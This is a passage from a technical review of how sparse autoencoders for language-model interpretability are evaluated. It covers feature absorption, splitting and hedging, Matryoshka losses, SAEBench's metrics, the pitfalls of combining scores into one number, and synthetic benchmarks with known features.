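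Some researchers use the word for a different fault. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), absorption means that "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single "fruit" direction. Suppose k of these specific features are active, each with a distinctive part of size α. Separate latents cost kλ in sparsity penalty, while one shared latent costs λ plus an error of kα². The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

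$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

On synthetic data, this threshold predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. An SAE with this fault could still score perfectly on the first-letter test, because its general latent fires every time and only the specific latents are missing.

### When one latent becomes several

With absorption, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover, whereas feature splitting removes it altogether. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. One latent fires on each mark either way, so L0 stays the same, but the separate latents improve reconstruction because they also identify the mark. Keeping the general latent as well would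 add another active latent at each mark.

Splitting can raise an automated interpretability score because the narrower latents are easy to describe. The description "commas", for example, perfectly predicts when the comma latent fires. But if the three marks are equally common, the best single latent catches only a third of all punctuation, with an F1 of 0.5, and anyone who wants to detect or remove punctuation has to find all three latents. Splitting may explain why, as dictionaries in SAEBench got wider, their latents generally became more interpretable but most designs got worse at isolating concepts.

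Splitting can also provide a reasonable level of detail. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They did not consider this a problem in itself, because both latents were easy to identify and some tasks call for the distinction. Absorption is harder to defend, because an animal latent that doesn't fire on dogs looks like an ordinary animal latent until someone tests it on dogs.

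A split can still mislead someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the model may use the general category, "punctuation", in which case a dictionary with only the three narrow latents has no latent for that category.

### Whether any width is the right one

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs approach a complete set of indivisible units. If wider dictionaries split latents until none could be split further, a large enough SAE would show the right level of detail.

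To test whether a smaller SAE's features were complete, researchers inserted latents from a larger SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. If a latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined SAE now represents it twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these fired on "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever that latent was active.

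To test whether latents are indivisible, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It broke the direction of an "Albert Einstein" latent into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

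Absorption would produce some of these results, because a dog latent that has absorbed "animal" breaks down neatly into "dog" and "animal". Combining independent features would also produce some of them. An SAE can lower L0 by firing one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for colour and shape, even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that latents in large ones can be divided. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific that its parts do not capture. Leask and colleagues leave open whether definitive units exist. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task.

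### When the dictionary is too narrow

A narrower dictionary has fewer specific latents and so less absorption, but it tends to mix features because some of them have no latent of their own. Features also mix at low L0, but there it is because only a few latents can be active on each input.

Suppose the SAE in the animal example has only one latent and no bias. A pure animal latent leaves an error of 0.05, because it misses the dog direction on 5% of inputs. Adding 0.3 of the dog direction to both its encoder and its decoder reduces the error to 0.035. L0 is 0.20 in both cases, so limiting L0 would not prevent the mixing. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that trained one-latent SAEs mix features this way, and that adding a second latent turns the mixing into absorption.

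| | One latent: mixing | Two latents: absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent's encoder | Animal plus some dog | Animal minus dog |
| Animal latent's decoder | Animal plus some dog | Animal |
| What training gains | Lower reconstruction error | Greater sparsity |
| Effect of widening further | Less mixing | More absorption |

To measure width-driven mixing in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. The hedging degree is how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus how far they moved along random directions. They compared decoders because absorption by a new latent should change only the old latents' encoders.

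Across SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536, the hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any width. L0 had a much smaller effect than width. In one case, a new latent represented stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute of such links. An evaluator who narrows a dictionary to reduce absorption should therefore expect more mixing.

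### The Matryoshka loss

The Matryoshka SAE tries to keep general latents intact in a wide dictionary. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the SAE has 65,536 latents and encodes each activation once. It first reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone and records the squared error. It then adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents and records the error again, and repeats this at 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Apart from a term to revive dead latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

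$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{m_j}\rVert_2^2$$

Here x̂ with subscript m_j is the reconstruction from the first m_j latents. The first group has to reconstruct everything as well as it can without the later groups, so it tends to learn general concepts. Its latents cannot turn off when a more specific latent activates, because the specific latent may be in a later group. The animal example shows this with one latent in the first group and the dog latent in the second, again without a bias.

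| Dictionary | L0 | Error, animal latent alone | Error, both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Absorbed | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Animal latent with one-sixth dog | 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.042 |

With absorption, the first group reconstructs nothing when the input is a dog, so the loss doubles. But the dictionary with the lowest loss in the table mixes some "dog" into the animal latent. The first group is in effect a narrow SAE, and mixing features lowers its loss for the same reason.

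Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs of the same width on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train and reconstructed slightly worse, though at higher L0 the language model's loss was about the same with either kind of SAE spliced in. Automated interpretability scores were similar for the two designs, so an evaluator relying on those scores and explained variance would have had no reason to prefer the Matryoshka SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on synthetic data despite poor reconstruction.

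In a smaller model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent that still fired on "Lily", and also learned specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

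The first-letter test does not measure the mixing that the nested loss encourages. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to reduce this mixing by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. For hierarchical features, mixing adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so the two effects can cancel with the right weights. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave a nearly perfect SAE.

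On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This produced less splitting and better sparse probing than either equal weights or an ordinary SAE, and absorption stayed low. But no single set of weights can balance splitting and absorption for every feature, and the best setting differed between SAEBench's two tests of concept separation. Results on one were best with a multiplier of about 0.75, while results on the other improved as the inner groups gained weight, and the researchers could not explain why.

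## Building a set of complementary metrics

Mixing, absorption and splitting each inflate some score. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing metrics that miss different problems, so that a gain from exploiting one metric comes with a loss on another.

| Change in the SAE | Score that improves | Score that should get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Latents mix correlated features | Reconstruction at low L0 | Damage to other concepts when someone removes a latent |
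| Specific latents absorb general ones | L0 | Absorption score |
| General latents split | Automated interpretability | Accuracy of the best single latent for the general concept |
| More latents fire on each input | Loss recovered | L0, and often automated interpretability |

Two measures complement each other only if the same shortcut cannot improve both. Reporting explained variance alongside loss recovered offers little protection against shortcuts, for example, because a lookup table with one latent per activation would score perfectly on both. The table would score poorly on sparse probing, since a latent that fires on a single activation can't detect a concept.

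### An early set of metrics

Gao and colleagues built such a set in 2024. They argued that better reconstruction at a given sparsity was not the end goal, and added three tests to the usual measurements of reconstruction error and the model's loss.

The first metric was probe loss, which measures whether the SAE has learned concepts that a good SAE should contain. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to each latent separately and recorded the lowest loss.

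Another test checks whether an explanation is too broad. In one case from Bills and colleagues, a latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every "stop" scored well. Checking for such false alarms with GPT-4 would have been extremely expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used Neuron to Graph (N2G), which describes a latent as a set of token patterns. N2G cuts an activating text down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent to at least half its original strength, then replaces tokens that don't affect the activation with wildcards. Precision is the share of pattern matches on which the latent fires, and recall is the share of the latent's firings that the patterns match.

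Ablation sparsity measures how specific a latent's effect on the model's output is. The evaluator sets one latent to zero at one token and records how the model's score for every word in its vocabulary changes, at that token and later ones. With V vocabulary entries and T positions, this gives a list e of VT changes:

$$\text{ablation sparsity}=\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert e\rVert_1}{\lVert e\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

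If the latent changes n of the entries equally and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is n/VT, so a lower value means a more specific effect. SAE latents in GPT-2 small scored 10% to 14%, while single entries of the activation vector scored 60%, close to the 64% expected from random changes.

Wider dictionaries generally did better on all of these measures, but L0 had mixed effects. Raising it made token patterns worse at explaining the latents, but it improved probing and made the latents' effects more specific. At an L0 of 512, close to the layer's 768 dimensions, probing and ablation sparsity got worse too. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, however, token patterns explained the latents well at that L0. A quarter of the latents in such an SAE fire on each token, and a latent that fires almost everywhere is trivial to describe. Someone using only the explanation score would have preferred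 this nearly dense code.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues turned the approach into a standard suite, SAEBench, which groups eight metrics under four capabilities. They also report how long each metric takes to run on a consumer graphics card.

| Capability | Metric | Minutes per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | 9 |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | 9 |
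| Concept detection | Sparse probing | 3 |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | 26 |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | 45 |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 6 |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 2 |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | 10 |

Disentanglement means that separate concepts have separate latents. The full suite takes about 110 minutes per SAE, plus two and a half hours of preparation once per model.

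Sparse probing in SAEBench covers 35 tasks, including professions, programming languages and news topics. For each task, the evaluator averages every latent's activation over the tokens of a text and keeps the K latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a logistic regression on those latents and test it on 1,000 new texts. Comparing accuracy at different values of K shows how widely a concept is spread across latents. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page for a public SAE with 16,000 latents, gives an accuracy of 0.76 with one latent, 0.88 with five and 0.96 with all of them. The SAE keeps most of the information these tasks need, but the best single latent holds only part of it. Probing entries of the activation vector directly gives 0.65 at the same layer.

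### Tests that intervene on latents

RAVEL ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models") tests whether latents can change one fact while leaving related facts alone. Suppose the evaluator wants the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. They encode the activations at "Paris" and "Tokyo", then train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the edited latents back into an activation, and the model continues from it. The cause score measures how often the targeted fact changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The final score is their average.

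With an accurate reconstruction, a mask that copied nothing would score about 0.5 on this average, because it would have perfect isolation and no effect. Copying everything would also score about 0.5, since the mask would then have full effect but no isolation. A supervised method that learns its own directions reached 0.87, so the useful range is roughly 0.5 to 0.87. Chanin measured 0.71 for a public SAE with 65,000 latents, which is a little over halfway up that range.

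SCR asks whether removing a few latents can cure a classifier of a bias. In one version, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They find the n latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, set them to zero, and test the biased classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is

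$$S_{\text{SCR}}=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where A is accuracy at predicting profession and the oracle is a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, the oracle 95%, and the classifier without the gender latents 74%, the score is 0.4. Absorption would lower it, because some information about gender would remain in latents outside the chosen n. Mixing would lower it too, because removing a gender latent would also remove part of the information about profession.

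TPP extends this idea to datasets without a built-in bias. The evaluator trains one classifier for each of five classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, and finds the n latents that contribute most to each. They then zero the latents for class i and record D_ij, the drop in accuracy of the classifier for class j:

$$S_{\text{TPP}}=\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,D_{ii}-\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,D_{ij}$$

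If zeroing the accountant latents lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 5 on average, that class contributes 0.25 to the score. Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, but in their results a higher score is better.

The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE can be used to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The evaluator discards latents that fire too often on ordinary Wikipedia text, then keeps the 10 or 20 that fire most often on biology papers. Whenever one of these fires, the evaluator replaces its activation with a large negative value. The evaluator tries 16 combinations of settings and counts only those that preserve at least 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history. The score is the largest drop in accuracy on biology questions that the model could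 previously answer. The 16,000-latent SAE on Neuronpedia scored 0.08, which means the best permitted combination made the model miss only 8% of those questions.

Setting latents to zero is a stricter test of whether the evaluator has found the whole concept than setting them to large negative values. A large negative value in one latent can outweigh copies of the concept in other latents, whereas zeroing it removes only what that latent contributed. This is why Karvonen and colleagues added SCR and TPP to the existing tests. They varied n, the number of latents zeroed, from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results because a person could reasonably inspect that many. Architectures ranked similarly for n between 5 and 50, but not at 500.

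### Where the scores disagree

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They used seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and P-anneal, a variant whose sparsity penalty changes during training. Widths ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data could not explain the results.

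On Gemma 2 2B, the widest Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing) at L0 values between 40 and 200. On the suite's release page, however, Karvonen and colleagues call the Matryoshka SAEs only "near best" on sparse probing. On loss recovered at an L0 below 100, the same design ranked fifth of seven, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Similarly, Gated SAEs beat P-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but did worse on absorption.

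Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead, and wide ReLU SAEs, which had the worst loss recovered, were the best at probing with a single latent. On Pythia 160M, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly, which would make a test built on those concepts less informative about its SAEs.

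The metrics also diverged as dictionary width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every architecture, but absorption and SCR worsened for most. Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception, with only slightly more absorption and generally better SCR. In the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, greater width also improved the first two metrics but worsened absorption, SCR and TPP.

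Splitting is one possible cause, and another is that zeroing 20 latents disturbs a smaller fraction of a wide dictionary. The researchers checked the second by zeroing up to 500 latents, and most architectures without a hierarchy still did worse when wider. They did not rule out training length as a cause. At an L0 of 40, the average latent fires about 4.9 million times during training in the narrowest dictionary and 0.3 million times in the widest, so some latents in wide SAEs may have been trained on too few activations.

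An early version of SAEBench shows how a defect can improve a score. In December 2024, the team reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs, and concluded that the field's pursuit of better reconstruction had made absorption worse. With improved training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The team attributed the original result to the many latents that never fired. This makes sense because an SAE with many dead latents is in effect a narrow one, and narrow SAEs have less absorption. With a count of live latents next to the absorption score, readers could have noticed the problem.

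### Comparing curves across L0

The best level of sparsity also depends on the metric. Automated interpretability scores are often best at low L0, while sparse probing and SCR tend to peak at intermediate values. Loss recovered and absorption improve as L0 rises. So do RAVEL and TPP, which were best at an L0 above 400, well beyond the range most researchers use. SCR and TPP are closely related, and Karvonen and colleagues have no firm explanation for why the two tests give their best results at different L0 values.

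Comparing SAE designs at a single setting can mistake an effect of L0 for an improvement in design. For example, a new SAE with an L0 of 150 will probably do better on TPP than an old one with an L0 of 50, even if the designs are equally good. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each design at L0 values between 20 and 200, with baselines trained in the same way, and comparing the whole curve for each metric. Designs that rely on a sparsity penalty rarely hit a target L0 exactly, which is another reason to compare curves.

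*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives similar advice for engineering in general. It calls a method Pareto-dominated if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, and recommends comparing the sets of non-dominated settings. This works well with two metrics but becomes less useful as more are added. If two SAEs are equally good and the metrics are independent, the chance that one dominates the other is 50% with two metrics but less than 1% with eight. With a large suite of metrics, most pairs of SAEs will therefore remain unranked until the evaluator decides which metrics matter.

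### Metrics that move together

The eight scores are far from independent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compares them across 246 of the SAEBench SAEs, mostly using rank correlations. Loss recovered had a correlation of 0.97 with RAVEL and 0.77 with TPP, although those two benchmarks are meant to test whether concepts have separate latents. Its correlation with automated interpretability was −0.66 overall and −0.88 among the narrowest SAEs.

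The paper's explanation is that an SAE must capture a concept before anyone can test whether it isolates that concept. This fits how RAVEL works, because whatever the latents miss about Paris is lost from the edited activation, which can disturb facts that should stay the same. When Karvonen and colleagues added the missing part back, the score often fell by about 0.02, probably because that part still ties Paris to France.

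But differences in L0 could produce much of this pattern. The analysis ranks SAEs within each model and width without holding L0 fixed, and loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP all rise with L0 while interpretability often falls. At a fixed L0, the metrics agree less, because Matryoshka SAEs lead on RAVEL and TPP despite reconstructing worse than several other designs. An evaluator who dropped RAVEL because of its 0.97 correlation would lose some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

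SCR also adds information beyond loss recovered and automated interpretability. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* multiplies each SAE's ranks on those two metrics, so the product is high only if both ranks are high. This product had a correlation of 0.46 with SCR and 0.26 with sparse probing, so neither SCR nor sparse probing can be predicted closely from the other two metrics.

A suite can also miss faults that none of its metrics covers. SAEBench's interpretability score averages over 1,000 live latents with equal weight, but a few latents often supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the more than 600 SAEs that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examines, the ten most frequently firing latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The paper proposes a test that samples latents according to their share of the activation. A judge reads a latent's description and ranks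 three texts by how strongly they activate it. For the quarter of latents with the largest shares, the judge ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest and 17% for guessing. An equal-weight average therefore slightly overstates the interpretability of the latents that a user will meet most often. That quarter also contained more latents with nearly identical directions, a redundancy that SAEBench's main scores do not measure directly.

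### Combining the scores into one number

Karvonen and colleagues argue that their metrics cannot be meaningfully combined into a single number, even though one would make SAEs easy to rank. Someone removing knowledge from a model and someone reading latents by hand need different things, so any weighting of the metrics would suit one person better than the other. The metrics also differ in scale and noise.

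Weighting every metric equally would also favour dense SAEs, because of the designers' choice of tests. Higher L0 improves loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP, which make up half of the suite.

Putting the scores on a common scale creates another problem. *Autoencoder Architectures for Athlete Performance Scoring from Wearable Telemetry* (2026) combines reconstruction error with Q, a measure of how interpretable the latent score is:

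$$\text{Score}=\alpha\,(1-\text{MSE}_{\text{norm}})+(1-\alpha)\,Q$$

The normalised error is 0 for the best candidate and 1 for the worst. The paper sets α to 0.5 by convention and also reports the results for 0.3 and 0.7, which shows how much the choice of weight matters. It does not show how much the set of candidates matters. Here is an invented example with α = 0.5:

| SAE | MSE | Q | Score with A and B only | Score with all three |
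|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.50 | | 0.25 |

Adding C, which is worse than A and B on both measures, makes B overtake A. With only two candidates, the formula treats a small difference in error as the largest possible one. C widens the range of errors, so the same difference counts for less.

A combined score would need fixed endpoints for each metric, such as a simple baseline and a supervised upper limit, which SCR already has. It would also need weights based on a particular use and a correction for metrics that largely duplicate one another. Sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would turn small random differences into large ones. Each metric must also be reliable, and Chanin found that SCR and TPP are unreliable at their usual settings. In the same study, the rankings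 from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs but only 0.08 for similar ones, so the weights would largely determine which of several similar SAEs scored highest.

Gao and colleagues combined explainability and language model loss into one measure without having to choose weights. They used the N2G patterns to predict each latent's activation, passed the predictions through the decoder, and measured the language model's loss when the decoder's output replaced the model's original activation. An SAE does well only if its latents are explainable and the explained part preserves the model's predictions. Errors on frequently active latents automatically count for more. Wider and sparser SAEs did better on this measure. The method doesn't test whether concepts have separate latents, and it is limited by N2G, which captures only simple token patterns.

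The unlearning test avoids weights in a different way. It requires 99% accuracy on other subjects, then ranks SAEs only by how much biology knowledge they remove. This works because the intended use makes clear which side effects are unacceptable.

### What recent releases report

Papers on training methods have begun to use broad sets of metrics. *C²R* (2026) proposes a way to reduce splitting and absorption. It reports scores for both, as well as for reconstruction, automated interpretability and disentanglement, all based on SAEBench's code. In its tests, Matryoshka SAEs were the only design to lose some of the language model's performance.

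Large public releases report fewer metrics. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report L0, the increase in the model's loss, the share of variance left unexplained, how often latents fire, and automated interpretability scores. They note that there is no consensus on a reliable metric, and include no results for sparse probing, absorption or disentanglement. Yet they trained the SAEs with a Matryoshka loss because, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it has a record of reducing absorption. Readers cannot tell from the reported scores whether it did so here, and SAEBench suggests that the loss may have reduced reconstruction quality somewhat.

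The interpretability results for Gemma Scope 2 also differ from SAEBench's. In the 1-billion-parameter model, higher L0 and greater width improved reconstruction but had little effect on interpretability. One reason may be that training penalised latents that fire often and eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, and raising L0 would normally produce more of them. The suite's L0 targets also stop at 150, so they don't cover most of SAEBench's range.

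*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for seven Qwen models, instead uses applications to argue for the SAEs' quality. It also reports each SAE's width and L0, and says that almost all have a negligible number of dead latents. In one application, it traces a reply that wrongly switched from English to Chinese to a Chinese-language latent, then fixes the reply by suppressing that latent. This is good evidence that the latent is useful for that purpose, but it gives little help in choosing between the versions with an L0 of 50 and 100.

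## Comparing scores with known features and random controls

A suite of metrics can rank SAEs, but it does not show how far the best one is from a correct dictionary or from a meaningless one. With synthetic data, we can measure the distance from a correct dictionary because the features are known. Random controls help us judge the distance from a meaningless one by showing how well an SAE can score when part of what it should have learned is set at random instead.

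### Synthetic data with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to resemble the activations of a language model. Its 16,384 features have random directions in 768 dimensions, so they overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, roughly what the researchers would expect in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B with a billion features. They arranged 10,880 of the features into 128 trees to imitate categories. A feature in a tree can fire only when its parent fires, and siblings never fire together. Weak random correlations link the features, and a few features fire hundreds of times as often as the rarest. Every activation is still an exact sum of feature directions plus a constant, matching the assumption behind SAEs.

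The benchmark scores directions and firing separately. For directions, it pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs. With L latents, N features and all directions scaled to length 1, the matched cosine similarity, or MCC, is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}}\lvert w_j\cdot d_i\rvert$$

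where w_j is the direction of latent j and d_i that of feature i.

To score firing, the benchmark matches each latent to the feature closest to its direction and treats the latent as a detector of that feature. It then averages the latents' F1 scores. Several latents may share a feature here, so an SAE whose latents all copied one easy feature could get a high F1. To catch this, the benchmark also reports how many different features the latents match.

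Even when the true features are known, an SAE can get better at finding their directions while getting worse at detecting when they fire. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more, every SAE's score for directions (MCC) rose and its score for firing (F1) fell. MCC rose because strong firings make a direction easier to find, and F1 fell because weak firings are hard to tell from interference.

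The main experiment used SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance, the same pattern as in SAEBench. Their best F1 was about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain enough information for a linear classifier to detect these features almost perfectly, and the SAEs fail to use some of it. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because each one has a threshold tuned for F1, while a latent counts as firing whenever it is above zero.

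An SAE of this width cannot reach a perfect MCC, because 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features. According to *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, an online post about the benchmark, even a decoder of this width trained on the true firings reaches only about 0.87. The best SAE in the original experiments had an MCC of 0.78, about 0.09 below that practical limit.

The post also describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 ran experiments in a loop to improve the scores, raising F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84 within about two days. One of its changes was an encoder that refines its answer over several steps. With more than three steps, explained variance rose but the latents no longer tracked the features well. A reader reported an F1 of 0.989 with another method, which switches off latents that contribute too little to the reconstruction.

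These gains may not carry over to real models. The post's author suspects that Claude fitted its design too closely to one synthetic dataset, and early tests on language models were inconclusive. A poor result on SynthSAEBench is more convincing than a good one, because an SAE that cannot recover features when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to recover them when some of those assumptions fail.

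### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but recovers poorly

Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse of Matryoshka SAEs on SynthSAEBench: they have the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. Matching Pursuit picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains:

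$$r_{t+1}=r_t-(w\cdot r_t)\,w$$

Here r_t is the remainder after t steps, r_0 is the activation, and w is the direction with the largest dot product with r_t.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposed this encoder because ordinary SAEs rely on the implicit assumption that features are nearly perpendicular, which limits their ability to extract correlated features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adds that models show signs of hierarchical and multi-dimensional features, which the usual picture of features as separate directions leaves out.

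To find out why the Matching Pursuit SAE recovers features badly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. Explained variance rose for the Matching Pursuit SAE, while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for every other kind of SAE. The researchers conclude that the Matching Pursuit encoder uses accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction.

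For example, suppose a dictionary contains the correct directions of three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and only the first two features are active, each at strength 1. The activation is (1, 1), which fits the third direction best. Matching Pursuit therefore selects the third latent and reconstructs the activation perfectly with it alone, even though the third feature is absent. A TopK SAE that used the same directions in its encoder and fired two latents would also select the third, along with one of the others. But it would count their overlap twice and reconstruct (2, 1) or (1, 2), so its loss would penalise the mistake.

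With the same number of random directions, chance matches explain more of a vector when the space has fewer dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions, the one that best fits a given vector accounts for about 6% of its squared length in 256 dimensions but only 1% in 1,536.

Results on a language model are similar. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* compares several SAE designs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction at both L0 values tested, 85 and 265, but did worse than ordinary SAEs on sparse probing and had much more absorption. The post covers only three Matching Pursuit SAEs and is not presented as a rigorous study. Still, the tests with known features in SynthSAEBench and labelled concepts in Gemma led to the same conclusion, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

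### High explained variance with almost no recovery

Korznikov and colleagues ran a more crowded synthetic test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The directions are random, and a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with it, more than twice the figure for SynthSAEBench. The features fire independently, with 20 active on average. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which match the true number of features and the average number active. A feature counts as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

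In one version of the test, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because it strictly limits the number of active latents on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they do not test this explanation.

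In the other version, firing rates vary from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16, which is closer to real data. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The distribution of firing rates explains much of the gap between explained variance and the share of features recovered. The most frequent 9% of features produce about 59% of all firings, while the rarest third produce less than 0.2%. An SAE can therefore miss a thousand features with little effect on its explained variance.

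Unequal rates cannot explain the failures in the constant-rate version, because every feature matters equally there. Crowding probably contributes, since BatchTopK recovered every feature in the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*, where the directions were perpendicular. The training settings may matter too. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, whereas Matryoshka led in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. At an L0 of 20, ranking the four designs by reconstruction gave the same order as ranking them by recovery.

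Several differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting rankings of architectures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and they adapted the Matryoshka training to revive latents that had stopped firing. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic data and averaged recovery over features instead of matched pairs. Until someone reconciles the results, it is not safe to generalise either ranking.

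### Freezing parts of an SAE

The features in real activations aren't known, so Korznikov and colleagues used controls. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three versions with restricted training. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random initial decoder directions and learns only when each latent fires. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder weights, so it can learn thresholds and decoder directions but not which patterns its latents respond to. The soft-frozen SAE can adjust its decoder, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

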